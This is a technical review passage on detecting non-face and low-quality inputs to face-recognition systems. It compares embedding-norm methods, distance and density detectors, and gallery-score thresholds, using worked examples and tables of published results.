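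So the regularizer pushes vectors to grow, but the margin sharply raises the loss for hard images with long vectors. Suppose, with invented margins, that $m$ is 0.4 radians for a short vector and 0.6 for a long one, the scale $s$ is 64, and the only other person's centre is 75 degrees from the image. An easy image lies 30 degrees from its own centre. Lengthening its vector raises the first term from practically zero to 0.000015, so the regularizer outweighs the increase and the vector grows. A hard image lies 60 degrees from its own centre. The same lengthening raises its first term from 8.7 to 21.4, so its vector stays short unless $\lambda_g$ is enormous.

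Meng and colleagues prove that each image has exactly one best length, and that this length increases as the embedding gets closer to its own centre and further from the other centres. The proof assumes that $m$ and $g$ are convex, that $\lambda_g$ is large enough, and that the image has a centre of its own. An image of wallpaper has no such centre, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its embedding to be short.

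Encoding image quality in the embedding's length does not reduce recognition accuracy. MagFace scored between 0.02 and 0.19 percentage points above ArcFace on five benchmarks, and systems can still compare its embeddings by cosine. Adding up the embeddings of a video's frames without rescaling them first also weights the frames by quality.

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) uses the embedding's norm as a proxy for image quality, without training it for that purpose. The paper compared the norms of 1,534 training images, some of them artificially degraded, with scores from BRISQUE, a program that rates distortion in any kind of picture. By the last epoch, the norm had a correlation of 0.52 with quality as rated by BRISQUE, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variance. The norm tracked quality better than the network's probability for the correct person did, and the relationship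 appeared early in training.

AdaFace sets each image's margin from the norm of its embedding. When the norm is large, training emphasizes hard images, because the network can still learn from a clear face that it gets wrong. When the norm is small, training puts less emphasis on hard images, because they may be unidentifiable and the network could only fit them by using clues such as clothing colour.

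However, a correlation with BRISQUE is not very strong evidence of recognizability. In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues tested BRISQUE on XQLFW, a benchmark with many poor photographs, and found that discarding the images it rated worst raised the FNMR. They also compared AdaFace norms with three measures of *biometric utility*, which is how useful an image is for recognition. The norm rose with utility among low-utility faces but fell among high-utility ones, and they conclude that the norm alone is not an adequate guide to utility. This is less of a problem for a detector, which only has to find the low-utility faces.

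Belabbaci and colleagues make a more serious objection, which they take from an earlier method called QCFace. They say that motion blur, occlusion and lighting can inflate the norm, so that an unidentifiable face gets a high quality score. This is hard to reconcile with AdaFace's correlation unless it happens to only a minority of images. Even then, it could be a problem for a detector meant to catch those images.

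### Length in official quality software

Newer training methods have moved on from length alone. FunFace adds a measure based on class centres, and Belabbaci and colleagues add a learned score. MagFace itself has meanwhile become part of official software. ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for measuring the quality of face images, appeared in its final form in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*. Its reference implementation is OFIQ, short for Open Source Face Image Quality, as eu-LISA's *OFIQ* explains. (eu-LISA is the agency that runs the European Union's large border databases.)

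OFIQ gives each photograph an overall quality score and separate scores for specific features, such as whether the mouth is closed. Busch (2026) reports in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* that a 50-layer MagFace network computes the overall score, which ranges from 7 to 84 across his example faces. He also reports that OFIQ performed best in a NIST test of how much the false non-match rate falls when a system discards the worst images. Busch is not a neutral source, since he chaired a meeting of the software's user group, but NIST ran the test. A second version of OFIQ is in development, and eu-LISA was planning to integrate the software, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

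This is good evidence that length can rank faces. It is much weaker evidence about non-faces, because OFIQ runs a face detector before it scores anything, and the standard checks separately that the picture contains a single face. OFIQ also computes its score from the photograph with its own network, so an operator who has only embeddings from a different network can't compute it.

### A length test on an ImageNet encoder

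The clearest test of embedding length as an out-of-domain detector used a network for everyday objects, not faces. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) trained an encoder on ImageNet without labels. Their method, PolarReg, pulls together the embeddings of several *views* of each image, which are random crops with altered colours or blur. It also pushes the embedding lengths towards a *chi distribution* with 256 degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector of 256 independent standard normal numbers. These lengths average about 16, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

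If all views of image $i$ have the same length $\rho_i$, the pulling-together term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.5, and one has vectors of length 15 and the other of length 17. The sum is 141 if the image with less disagreement has the longer vectors, and 167 if it has the shorter ones. Training therefore favours short vectors for ambiguous images.

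Das and Chaudhari expected most images unlike the training data to have short vectors too. Their detector rejects an image if its length falls in the lower tail of the chi distribution. To reject 5% of ordinary images, for example, the threshold should be about 14.8. They compared various other images with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images:

| Out-of-domain images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, mild blur (1 pixel) | 0.50 |
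| ImageNet, stronger blur (4 pixels) | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, contrast halved | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, contrast cut to a tenth | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, averaged over 4 × 4 blocks | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, averaged over 8 × 8 blocks | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |

Failing to flag mildly altered images is arguably correct. Training included views with blur of up to 2 pixels and altered contrast, so the network had learned to ignore such changes, and a slightly blurred dog is still in domain. The results for galaxies and X-rays are more concerning, because these pictures look nothing like ImageNet images. An AUROC of about 0.8 means that when one of them is compared with an ordinary image, the ordinary image has the shorter vector about one time in five.

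The method's threshold should be known before training, with no need for calibration data. AUROC doesn't test this advantage, because it covers all thresholds at once. The advantage wouldn't carry over to ArcFace, because ArcFace's loss doesn't push the lengths towards a known distribution. An operator would have to measure the lengths of many good faces and set the threshold from those.

### Confidence as a separate output

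Some methods output a separate measure of confidence. Probabilistic embeddings replace the single point with a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the best guess at the embedding and its variance shows how uncertain that guess is, so a blurred face should get a large variance. Meng and colleagues object that this requires extra network blocks and that ordinary cosine matching can't use the variance. Probabilistic Face Embeddings, the best-known version, instead uses its own match score, which accounts for the variances.

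ScaleFace, by Kail and colleagues, makes a smaller change. ArcFace multiplies every cosine by the same scale, 64, and ScaleFace replaces that constant with a number $s(x)$ that the network computes for each image. The logit becomes $s(x)\cos\theta_j$, which is the plain softmax logit with $s(x)$ in place of the embedding's length. As before, a larger scale lowers the loss if the right person is closest and can raise it otherwise. The scale $s(x)$ therefore receives the direct gradient that the length had under plain softmax and lost under ArcFace's rescaling.

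The full comparison on IJB-C includes these methods. Higher is better, and ArcFace embeddings did the matching in every row:

| What decides which pairs to reject | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FMR of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.808 | 0.935 |
| ArcFace norm | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| MagFace norm | 0.907 | 0.965 |
| Probabilistic Face Embeddings | 0.920 | 0.970 |
| ScaleFace | 0.934 | 0.979 |

The plain norm does surprisingly well, tying with MagFace at the strict setting and beating it at the loose one, although MagFace was at a disadvantage because its lengths came from a different network than the one doing the matching. Kail and colleagues add that the norm is competitive when the system rejects few pairs but gets worse quickly when it rejects many. A detector for rare non-faces would reject few. But the test images come from a face benchmark, so the table shows how well each method finds difficult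 faces, not how well it detects non-faces.

*TransFIRA* trains a predictor on labels that it derives from class centres. For an image of person $y$, with $\mu_j$ the average embedding of person $j$, the main label is the *angular separation*

$$\cos(x,\mu_y)-\max_{j\neq y}\cos(x,\mu_j).$$

If an image has a cosine of 0.6 with its own centre and at most 0.2 with any other, the separation is 0.4. Any positive value means the nearest centre is the right one, so zero is a natural cutoff for calling an image recognizable. Computing the separation requires knowing who is in the picture, which an operator doesn't know for a new probe. TransFIRA therefore trains a copy of the recognition network to predict, from the image, the separation and the image's cosine with its own centre.

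In one of its side experiments, a linear layer on top of the frozen network learned to predict the first cosine, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the true values. Retraining the whole network raised the correlation to 0.86. Much of the information about recognizability was therefore missing from the original embedding, or at least not in a form that a linear layer could use.

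The methods differ in what an operator must have kept:

| Signal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Norm, including MagFace | The embedding before rescaling |
| Learned score of Belabbaci and colleagues | The embedding before rescaling, plus a small trained network |
| Probabilistic embedding | The variance, saved when the network processed the image |
| ScaleFace | The scale, which an extra branch computes from the network's second-to-last layer |
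| TransFIRA | The image and a second network |

The learned score in the second row is unusual because it uses only the embedding. But Belabbaci and colleagues train it together with the recognition network, so it doesn't come with an ordinary ArcFace model.

### Where length fails

No length test works on a gallery of embeddings rescaled to unit length, because they all have the same length. Templates made by averaging rescaled embeddings do vary in length, but that length measures how well the averaged frames agree. For example, averaging two video frames whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.6 gives a length of 0.89, while averaging two identical frames of wallpaper gives a length of 1.

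Norms from different networks also can't be compared directly. Doubling the output of a network's last layer doubles every norm but leaves the cosine similarities unchanged. A norm of 16 is typical for the encoder of Das and Chaudhari but near the bottom of MagFace's allowed range. Kim and colleagues call the norm "a model dependent quantity" and standardize it using the mean and standard deviation of the norms of recent training images. An operator can do much the same with known good faces, but has to recompute these statistics whenever the vendor updates the network.

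The most important failure for wallpaper is that a sharp, textured non-face may have a long embedding. Strong edges produce strong signals, and the argument about cancelling pulls doesn't show that these signals cancel. The experiments on norms by Meng, Kim, Babnik and Kail and their colleagues used face images, so they don't show how long a face-recognition network's embeddings of textured non-faces are.

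The nearest evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Out-of-domain images often produced large norms in the network's last block of layers, which made them hard to tell from in-domain ones. The block before it separated them better. To choose a block without out-of-domain images, they cut each training picture into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces, and picked the block whose norm was largest for intact pictures relative to shuffled ones.

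With that block, the norm detected a dataset of textures with an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 31%. It did worse on photographs of places, at 0.85 and 63%. The good result on textures depends on an inner layer that an operator with only embeddings can't access. However, the method selected the last block in two of the three ImageNet networks tested, so the last block isn't always the wrong choice.

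A non-face with a long vector would pass any test that rejects only short ones. With MagFace, at least, adding an upper limit could also reject the faces that are easiest to recognize, because training gives them the longest vectors.

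## How well do distance and density detectors work on face embeddings?

A sharp image of wallpaper can have an embedding of ordinary length but a direction unlike that of any face's embedding. An operator can check for this by comparing the embedding with a large collection of embeddings of known faces. Distance detectors measure how far the new embedding is from the collection, and density detectors estimate how crowded the collection is around it. Most of the evidence for both comes from networks that classify everyday objects. Face recognition adds a complication, because nearly everyone who uses the system is absent from its training data.

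### Distance to fitted Gaussians

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each training class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings. They average the embeddings of each class $c$ to get its mean $\mu_c$. They then subtract from every training embedding the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences. This matrix records how much embeddings of the same class vary in each direction. The suspicion score of a new embedding $x$ is its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class mean:

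$$M(x)=\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of the same size counts for more in directions where embeddings of one class hardly vary.

The score can be badly wrong when embeddings differ in length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that with some ImageNet networks, the detector gave short vectors low suspicion scores whether or not the images were in domain. Black and single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector often missed them, although a simple length test might have caught them. Rescaling embeddings to length one before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection across 44 networks. Face-recognition systems usually rescale embeddings anyway, so an operator who works with stored templates will probably avoid this problem.

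### Distance to the nearest known faces

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption, which failed a statistical test on their own embeddings. They rescale every embedding to length one and sort the reference embeddings by their distance from the new embedding $f$. The score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $f_{(k)}$:

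$$r_k(f)=\lVert f-f_{(k)}\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta_{(k)}},$$

where $\theta_{(k)}$ is the angle between the two. They set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of in-domain images pass.

With $k=1$, a single bad reference image can make similar bad inputs look familiar. A larger $k$ helps, and Sun and colleagues use $k=50$ on CIFAR-10, but MS1MV3 has thousands of defective crops. If 50 of them were entirely black, a black probe's distance to its 50th nearest neighbor would still be zero.

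On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 29% over five out-of-domain datasets, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance still did better on three of the five, including house numbers (9% vs 28%) and textures (23% vs 27%). But it accepted 84% of the photographs of places, while the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 48%.

### A learned boundary

One-class models learn a boundary around the known faces. *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition* (2021) lists several, of which the one-class *support vector machine* is probably the best known. It finds a plane that separates the reference embeddings from the origin, as *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) explains. No such plane exists if the embeddings point in all directions, so the method usually replaces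 the ordinary dot product with a *kernel*, a function $K$ that measures similarity. A common choice is $K(f,f')=e^{-\gamma\lVert f-f'\rVert^2}$. The score of a new embedding is then

$$g(f)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,K(f_i,f)-\rho,$$

and the model rejects the input if the score is negative. Training chooses the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are zero for most reference embeddings $f_i$, so that only a small, preset share of the reference faces falls outside the boundary. With this kernel, $g$ is high where many of the weighted reference faces are close by, so the method resembles a smoothed nearest-neighbour detector.

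An operator who has examples of bad inputs can instead train an ordinary classifier to separate their embeddings from those of good faces. The classifier can be very accurate on the kinds of bad input it was trained on, but it may do much worse on other kinds.

### A case where two detectors disagree

Suppose the reference collection has four two-dimensional embeddings, at $(-2,1)$, $(-2,-1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and we fit one Gaussian to all of them. The mean is $(0,0)$, and the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the Mahalanobis score of a point $(x_1,x_2)$ is $x_1^2/4+x_2^2$. Each reference point has a score of 2 and is a distance of 2 from its nearest neighbour.

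| New input | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest reference point |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (0, 0) | 0 | 2.24 |
| B, at (2, 2) | 5 | 1 |

The Mahalanobis detector, with a threshold of 3, accepts A and rejects B. The nearest-neighbour detector, with a threshold of 2.1, does the opposite. A Gaussian is densest at its mean, so fitting one to two separate groups assigns high density to the gap between them, where A lies. B deviates vertically, where the data vary little, so its Mahalanobis distance is large. But B is close to a reference point, and the nearest-neighbour distance treats all directions alike. With $k=2$, A's nearest-neighbour score is still 2.24 but B's is 3, so both detectors now give B a higher score than A.

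Whether A is suspicious depends on what kinds of input normally fall in the gap. A network that separates cats from trucks probably places nothing familiar between the two groups, but a face-recognition network may place other people's faces between two training people.

### New people are far from the training people

MS1MV3 has about 56 images per person, which is far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix in 512 dimensions for each person. This is not a serious problem for Lee and colleagues' method, because it estimates one shared matrix from all 5.2 million images.

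Using class means is much more troublesome. A training image ends up about 30 degrees from the centre of its own class. Suppose a new customer's embedding points in a direction unrelated to those of the training people. The highest of 93,431 random cosines in 512 dimensions is about 0.19, so the nearest class centre would be about 79 degrees away. A crop of wallpaper with a random embedding would be about as far from its nearest centre, so the detector would give the customer and the wallpaper about the same score.

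Real faces share part of their direction, so new customers are probably closer to the training people than this. But the detector has to rely on that smaller difference, and an operator who sets the threshold using training people would reject most customers. The operator should set it using people who were not in the network's training data.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) uses the highest cosine between an embedding and any class's stored direction. This score has the same weakness for faces. Adding the extra final layer typical of face-recognition methods didn't improve detection on CIFAR images.

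One way round the problem is to ignore identity and fit a single Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the reference faces together:

$$M_0(f)=(f-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(f-\mu_0).$$

This score doesn't penalize a face for lying between the people in the training set. It also needs less storage. The mean and covariance take up about 132,000 numbers, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector that stores all of MS1MV3 needs about 2.7 billion.

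*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) also uses $M_0$, but subtracts it from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance $M$, which it finds often fails on images similar to the training data. For faces this correction may well be counterproductive, because the difference mostly indicates whether the input resembles a particular training person, while the subtracted $M_0$ does not penalize faces just because they belong to people outside the training set.

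A single Gaussian gives a useful score only if face embeddings avoid some directions. If they filled the sphere evenly, $\mu_0$ would be zero and $\Sigma_0$ would be the identity matrix divided by 512, so every embedding of length one would score exactly 512, whether or not it came from a face. But if faces varied along one axis with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a non-face 0.1 from the average on that axis would have about 100 added to its score. Typical faces would score 512 give or take 32 if the Gaussian fits. Such directions may be scarce, since *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argue that training on a single kind of image removes the information that sets it apart from other kinds.

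It is unclear whether ArcFace's tight clusters help or hurt detection. Sun and colleagues found that a training method that produced more compact classes cut the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. But when Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a loss that pulls images towards their class centre, the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector fell from 0.948 to 0.937. That drop was small and measured on one set of object images, and Ray trained part of the detector on house-number pictures from one of the test datasets, so neither result is much evidence about faces.

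### Feature space singularity

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the distance from a point where they expect out-of-domain inputs to gather. They pass images of random pixels through the trained network and average the resulting features to get a point $F^*$, the *singularity*. If $F(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$, the score is

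$$\mathrm{FSSD}(x)=\lVert F(x)-F^*\rVert,$$

and a *small* distance is suspicious. The method needs no reference faces to find the centre. If an operator rescales both the embedding and the centre to length one, the squared distance is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. That is twice the recognizability score of Deng and colleagues, apart from the choice of centre, which they computed from unrecognizable faces.

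Huang and colleagues explain the gathering by how networks learn. A network with random initial weights maps nearly all images close to one point, and training then moves the features of an image $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt}=-\sum_m\Theta(x,x_m)\,\nabla_mL.$$

Here $\nabla_mL$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image $x_m$, and $\Theta(x,x_m)$ measures how strongly a weight change that moves the features of $x_m$ also moves those of $x$. An image unlike all the training images has small values of $\Theta$, so its features hardly move during training. This account doesn't fit identity embeddings perfectly, since Deng and colleagues saw the centre of their unrecognizable-face cluster move a long way during training. The detector can still work because Huang and colleagues compute $F^*$ from the finished network.

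The main face experiment used a 50-layer network trained on 2.9 million web photographs of 64,736 celebrities from MS-1M. The in-domain test set had 50,000 MS-1M images of 16,184 people. These people were probably not in the training set, because the two counts of people form an exact 80/20 split. The "out-of-distribution" set was 50,000 video captures from IJB-C.

| Detector | AUROC | IJB-C images accepted when 80% of MS-1M images pass |
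|---|---|---|
| Feature space singularity | 0.867 | 22.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.825 | 29.6% |
| ODIN | 0.613 | 59.4% |
| Highest class probability | 0.600 | 61.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.526 | 64.2% |

ODIN and the highest class probability both depend on how well an image fits one of the training classes. If the people in the test images are new, none of the classes fits, so the poor results are not surprising.

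The experiment measures how well a detector tells web photographs from video captures. The captures often have worse pose, lighting and resolution, but they still show faces, and ArcFace's accuracy on IJB-C shows that many are recognizable. A detector with a perfect AUROC on this test would therefore reject many faces that a good system could identify. Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about example outliers, in this case ImageNet pictures. It did barely better than chance at flagging IJB-C, which could be the right behaviour for a detector meant to catch objects.

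A second experiment is more relevant to image quality. Huang and colleagues trained a network on sharp faces from CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, and tested whether detectors could find the faces labelled "blurry". Feature space singularity had an AUROC of 0.783 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.739. The researchers suspect that unclear labels may partly explain the low scores.

Non-faces appear only in a histogram that compares the distances of MS-1M faces and ImageNet pictures from $F^*$. As the distance grows, according to Huang and colleagues, the images change from non-faces and face-like patterns to poor faces and then to good ones. This hints that non-faces gather near degraded faces in at least one face-recognition network. But the paper gives no AUROC for this comparison, and a few example images can't show how many non-faces land among the good faces.

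### Which results need more than the embedding

An operator who has only embeddings can't reproduce the 0.867 or the 0.825, because feature space singularity and Mahalanobis distance both combined scores from many layers of the network in these experiments. Both methods also used gradients to alter each image slightly before scoring it, because this tends to shift the scores of in-domain images more than those of others.

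Lee and colleagues tested how much this extra access matters. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the out-of-domain images:

| What the Mahalanobis detector used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Final features and gradients | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Several layers and gradients | 0.991 | 3.6% |

AUROC falls only modestly without the extra access, but FPR95 is more than ten times as high. If face-recognition networks behave similarly, the published face results are far too optimistic for an operator with stored templates.

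| Method | Needs inner layers or gradients? | Version for embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Both, for the best results | Fit Gaussians to the embeddings |
| Nearest neighbours | No | The published method |
| One-class support vector machine | No | The standard method |
| Feature space singularity | Both, in the face experiments | Distance from the average embedding of random-pixel images |
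| ODIN | Gradients, plus class scores | None |

(The embedding-only version of feature space singularity still requires someone to run the random-pixel images through the network once.)

The detectors in the face experiments had a further advantage because Huang and colleagues tuned both distance methods on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets in the comparison, which included examples of the inputs the detectors were meant to catch. Techapanurak and colleagues object to this practice in general, because the distribution of out-of-domain inputs is normally unknown in advance. For example, an operator might have plenty of blurred faces to tune on but no images of a shirt pattern that later causes errors.

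### A classifier that shares the matcher's embedding

Sokolova, Savchenko and Nikolenko (2022), in *Open-set face identification with automatic detection of out-of-distribution images*, trained a small neural network to classify embeddings as "normal" or "rare". The system uses the same embedding for matching, so the check doesn't require processing the image again. If the network classifies an image as rare, the system does not identify it.

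They needed many labelled examples, so they searched VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, two large sets of celebrity photographs, for the images that a nearest-neighbour matcher most often got wrong. They labelled these images rare, and labelled images normal if they showed people whom the matcher identified more than 95% of the time. They also labelled photographs of children under 14 and adults over 55 as rare, because the standard training sets consist mostly of middle-aged celebrities. Finally, they altered normal images with noise, blur, rotation, cropping, greyscale conversion, a pencil-sketch or painting effect, transferred make-up and artificial ageing. The full collection had 150,000 images of each kind.

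The classifier correctly classified 94.8% of embeddings from a MobileNet network and 89.7% of those from InsightFace, an ArcFace network. Ordinary image networks that Sokolova and colleagues trained on the pixels for the same task reached 58.9%, because they overfitted. The embeddings evidently contain a lot of information about these alterations.

Sokolova and colleagues then measured how often a nearest-neighbour matcher identified people correctly, with and without the rejected images:

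| Embedding network | VGGFace2, all images | VGGFace2, accepted images | MS-Celeb-1M, all images | MS-Celeb-1M, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| MobileNet | 94.9% | 97.9% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| InsightFace | 83.7% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| FaceNet | 94.1% | 97.7% | 84.2% | 89.3% |

The gains look respectable for three of the networks, but rejected images don't count as failures. The VGGFace2 test had 26,172 normal images and 23,653 altered ones, so a perfect classifier would have rejected nearly half the test images.

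We can use the classifier's error rates to estimate how many of the rejected images the matcher would have identified correctly. With MobileNet embeddings from VGGFace2, the classifier rejected 1.9% of normal images and missed 1.6% of rare ones. If these rates held in the recognition test, the system rejected about 23,800 images, and the matcher would have identified about 92% of them correctly. With InsightFace, the same calculation gives about 84%, practically the same as the matcher's accuracy on the images the system kept. The classifier had learned to detect alterations that mostly did little harm to recognition.

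Sokolova and colleagues also tried to repair the rare embeddings by adding the difference between the average normal embedding and the average rare one. This raised the nearest-neighbour matcher's accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the alterations probably do more than shift all embeddings in a common direction.

The labels are a bigger concern than the accuracy. Clear photographs of children and pensioners are in domain, but a classifier trained on these labels learns to reject them. The approach would work equally well with better labels, such as wallpaper and blank crops as out of domain and clear faces of all ages as in domain. The study used only images of faces.

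### The missing test on non-faces

A limited search of recent preprints found no 2025 or 2026 test of these detectors on a current face-recognition network with real non-face inputs, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest recent work on faces, *FARE* (2025), combines face recognition with out-of-distribution detection but uses radar instead of photographs.

*Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space* (2021) detects outliers by fitting a curved surface, defined by quadratic equations, to about 6 million ArcFace embeddings of training photographs. Its test has about 99 ordinary faces for every outlier, which is more realistic than the equal numbers in the IJB-C experiment. But the 235 outliers are photographs from CPLFW, a face-recognition benchmark, chosen because a human can't tell who is in them, so this test doesn't cover wallpaper either.

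## Can comparison with enrolled faces expose an out-of-domain input?

Distance and density detectors need a large collection of reference faces, or a model fitted to one. A face-recognition system already compares every probe with its gallery of enrolled faces, so an operator could use those match scores to judge the input instead. A crop of wallpaper should resemble nobody in the gallery, so its best score should be low. This check needs almost no extra computation, but it measures resemblance to enrolled people, which is only an indirect test of whether the input is a face.

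### The best score and the size of the gallery

The simplest rule is the ordinary match threshold, which rejects a probe $f$ if

$$\max_i\,\langle f,g_i\rangle<\tau.$$

Suppose a stranger's score against any one enrolled person reaches $\tau$ with probability $p$. If the comparisons are independent, all $N$ scores are below $\tau$ with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the probability of at least one false match is $1-(1-p)^N$.

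| People enrolled | $p$ = 1 in 100,000 | $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the probability at 1%, an operator has to lower $p$ from one in 10,000 for a gallery of 100 people to one in a million for a gallery of 10,000. This can cause many more false non-matches. *Contamination at the Operating Point* tested one large network on about 10,000 people who were not in its training set. An FMR of one in 10,000 required a threshold of 0.20, and an FMR of one in a million required 0.53. The higher threshold raised the FNMR from 1.65% to 19%.

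The formula uses the same $p$ for every probe, which is probably wrong for non-faces. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one wallpaper crop in 1,000 matches 1% of people and the rest match nobody, so the average $p$ is one in 100,000. In a gallery of 10,000, the formula predicts that 9.5% of the crops will match someone. Only 0.1% will, but each of those will match about 100 people every time the camera captures that piece of wall.

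### The gap to the second-best person

An enrolled person should score much higher with their own template than with anyone else's, whereas a stranger may resemble several people about equally. A system can therefore require a minimum gap between the scores for the two best-matching people. A probe with top scores of 0.55 and 0.20 would pass, but one with 0.55 and 0.52 would not. A non-face embedded in a random direction would also fail, because its two best scores in a gallery of 10,000 typically differ by only about 0.01.

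The evidence for this rule comes from a study of statues. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) used general-purpose image networks to identify 306 bronze dwarfs in Wrocław from 1,691 photographs. Kargın simulated an unknown statue by removing all its photographs from the gallery. The thresholds accepted 90% of photographs of enrolled statues, including some that the system matched to the wrong statue.

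| Network | Unknown statues accepted, best score | Unknown statues accepted, gap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |

The gap helped every network, though it helped CLIP only a little. But an unknown dwarf corresponds to a person missing from the gallery, not to an out-of-domain input such as wallpaper. The gap also penalizes people who have a lookalike in the gallery. If identical twins both enrol, a perfect photograph of either one may have almost no gap.

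### A separate threshold for each person

Some people have many lookalikes and others have few, so a single threshold may be too loose for some and too strict for others. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017), Günther, Cruz and colleagues tested a way to adapt the threshold using *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample.

For each enrolled photograph, the method computes the cosine distance to every training photograph of somebody else. It multiplies these distances by 0.7, keeps the 500 smallest, and fits a Weibull distribution to them, which has a scale $\lambda$ and a shape $\kappa$. A probe at distance $d$ from the enrolled photograph then gets the score

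$$\Psi=e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

which estimates the probability that the probe belongs with that photograph.

Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, are enrolled, both with $\kappa=10$. Ann has many lookalikes and a $\lambda$ of 0.35, while Bob has few and a $\lambda$ of 0.56. A probe with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to either person is at a distance of 0.45. That distance gives a score of about 0.000004 for Ann and 0.89 for Bob, so the same similarity counts as a match for Bob but not for Ann.

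Günther and colleagues enrolled 602 people from LFW, a set of web photographs, using three pictures of each. The strangers included 4,096 people new to the system. The calibrated scores did better than plain cosine similarity at almost every false-alarm rate. But when the system misidentified 1% of strangers as enrolled people, it correctly identified only about 60% of the enrolled people. It correctly identified up to 96% when the test included no strangers.

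They also tried linear discriminant analysis, which learns a projection that pulls photographs of the same class together. They gave it photographs of 1,070 unenrolled people, labeled as a single "unknown" class. It rejected new photographs of those people well, but did much worse on people it had never seen, at least at low false-alarm rates. The researchers suspect that photographs of new strangers fall outside the cluster formed by the original 1,070. A detector trained on examples of wallpaper could likewise do poorly on shirt patterns.

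All the probes were photographs of faces, and the network was an older one. The method may even be risky if the gallery contains a non-face. If few training photographs resemble that non-face, its $\lambda$ will be large, and the system will accept a wide range of probes as matches.

### Adapters trained with negative faces

An *adapter* is a small network that converts an existing embedding into a new one in which enrolled people are easier to tell from everyone else. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, trained adapters on the enrolled photographs and on *negatives*, faces of people who are not enrolled. Only the adapter needs training, so an operator can add one to a closed commercial model.

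During training, the adapter assigns each photograph a probability $P_g$ of showing each enrolled person $g$. For an enrolled face, the loss rewards a high probability for the right person, with a margin like the one in other face-recognition losses. For a negative, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\log P_g,$$

which is lowest when every enrolled person has the same probability. With two people enrolled, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. This should keep the adapter from placing a stranger close to any one person. After training, the system drops the probabilities and compares the new 256-number embeddings by cosine, with a threshold as before.

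The table shows the share of enrolled probes that the system identified correctly when 1% of unknown probes reached the threshold. UCCS is a set of photographs taken on a university campus.

| Network and test | Original embeddings | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 network, UCCS | 44.9% | 56.7% |
| ArcFace, UCCS | 70.1% | 73.3% |
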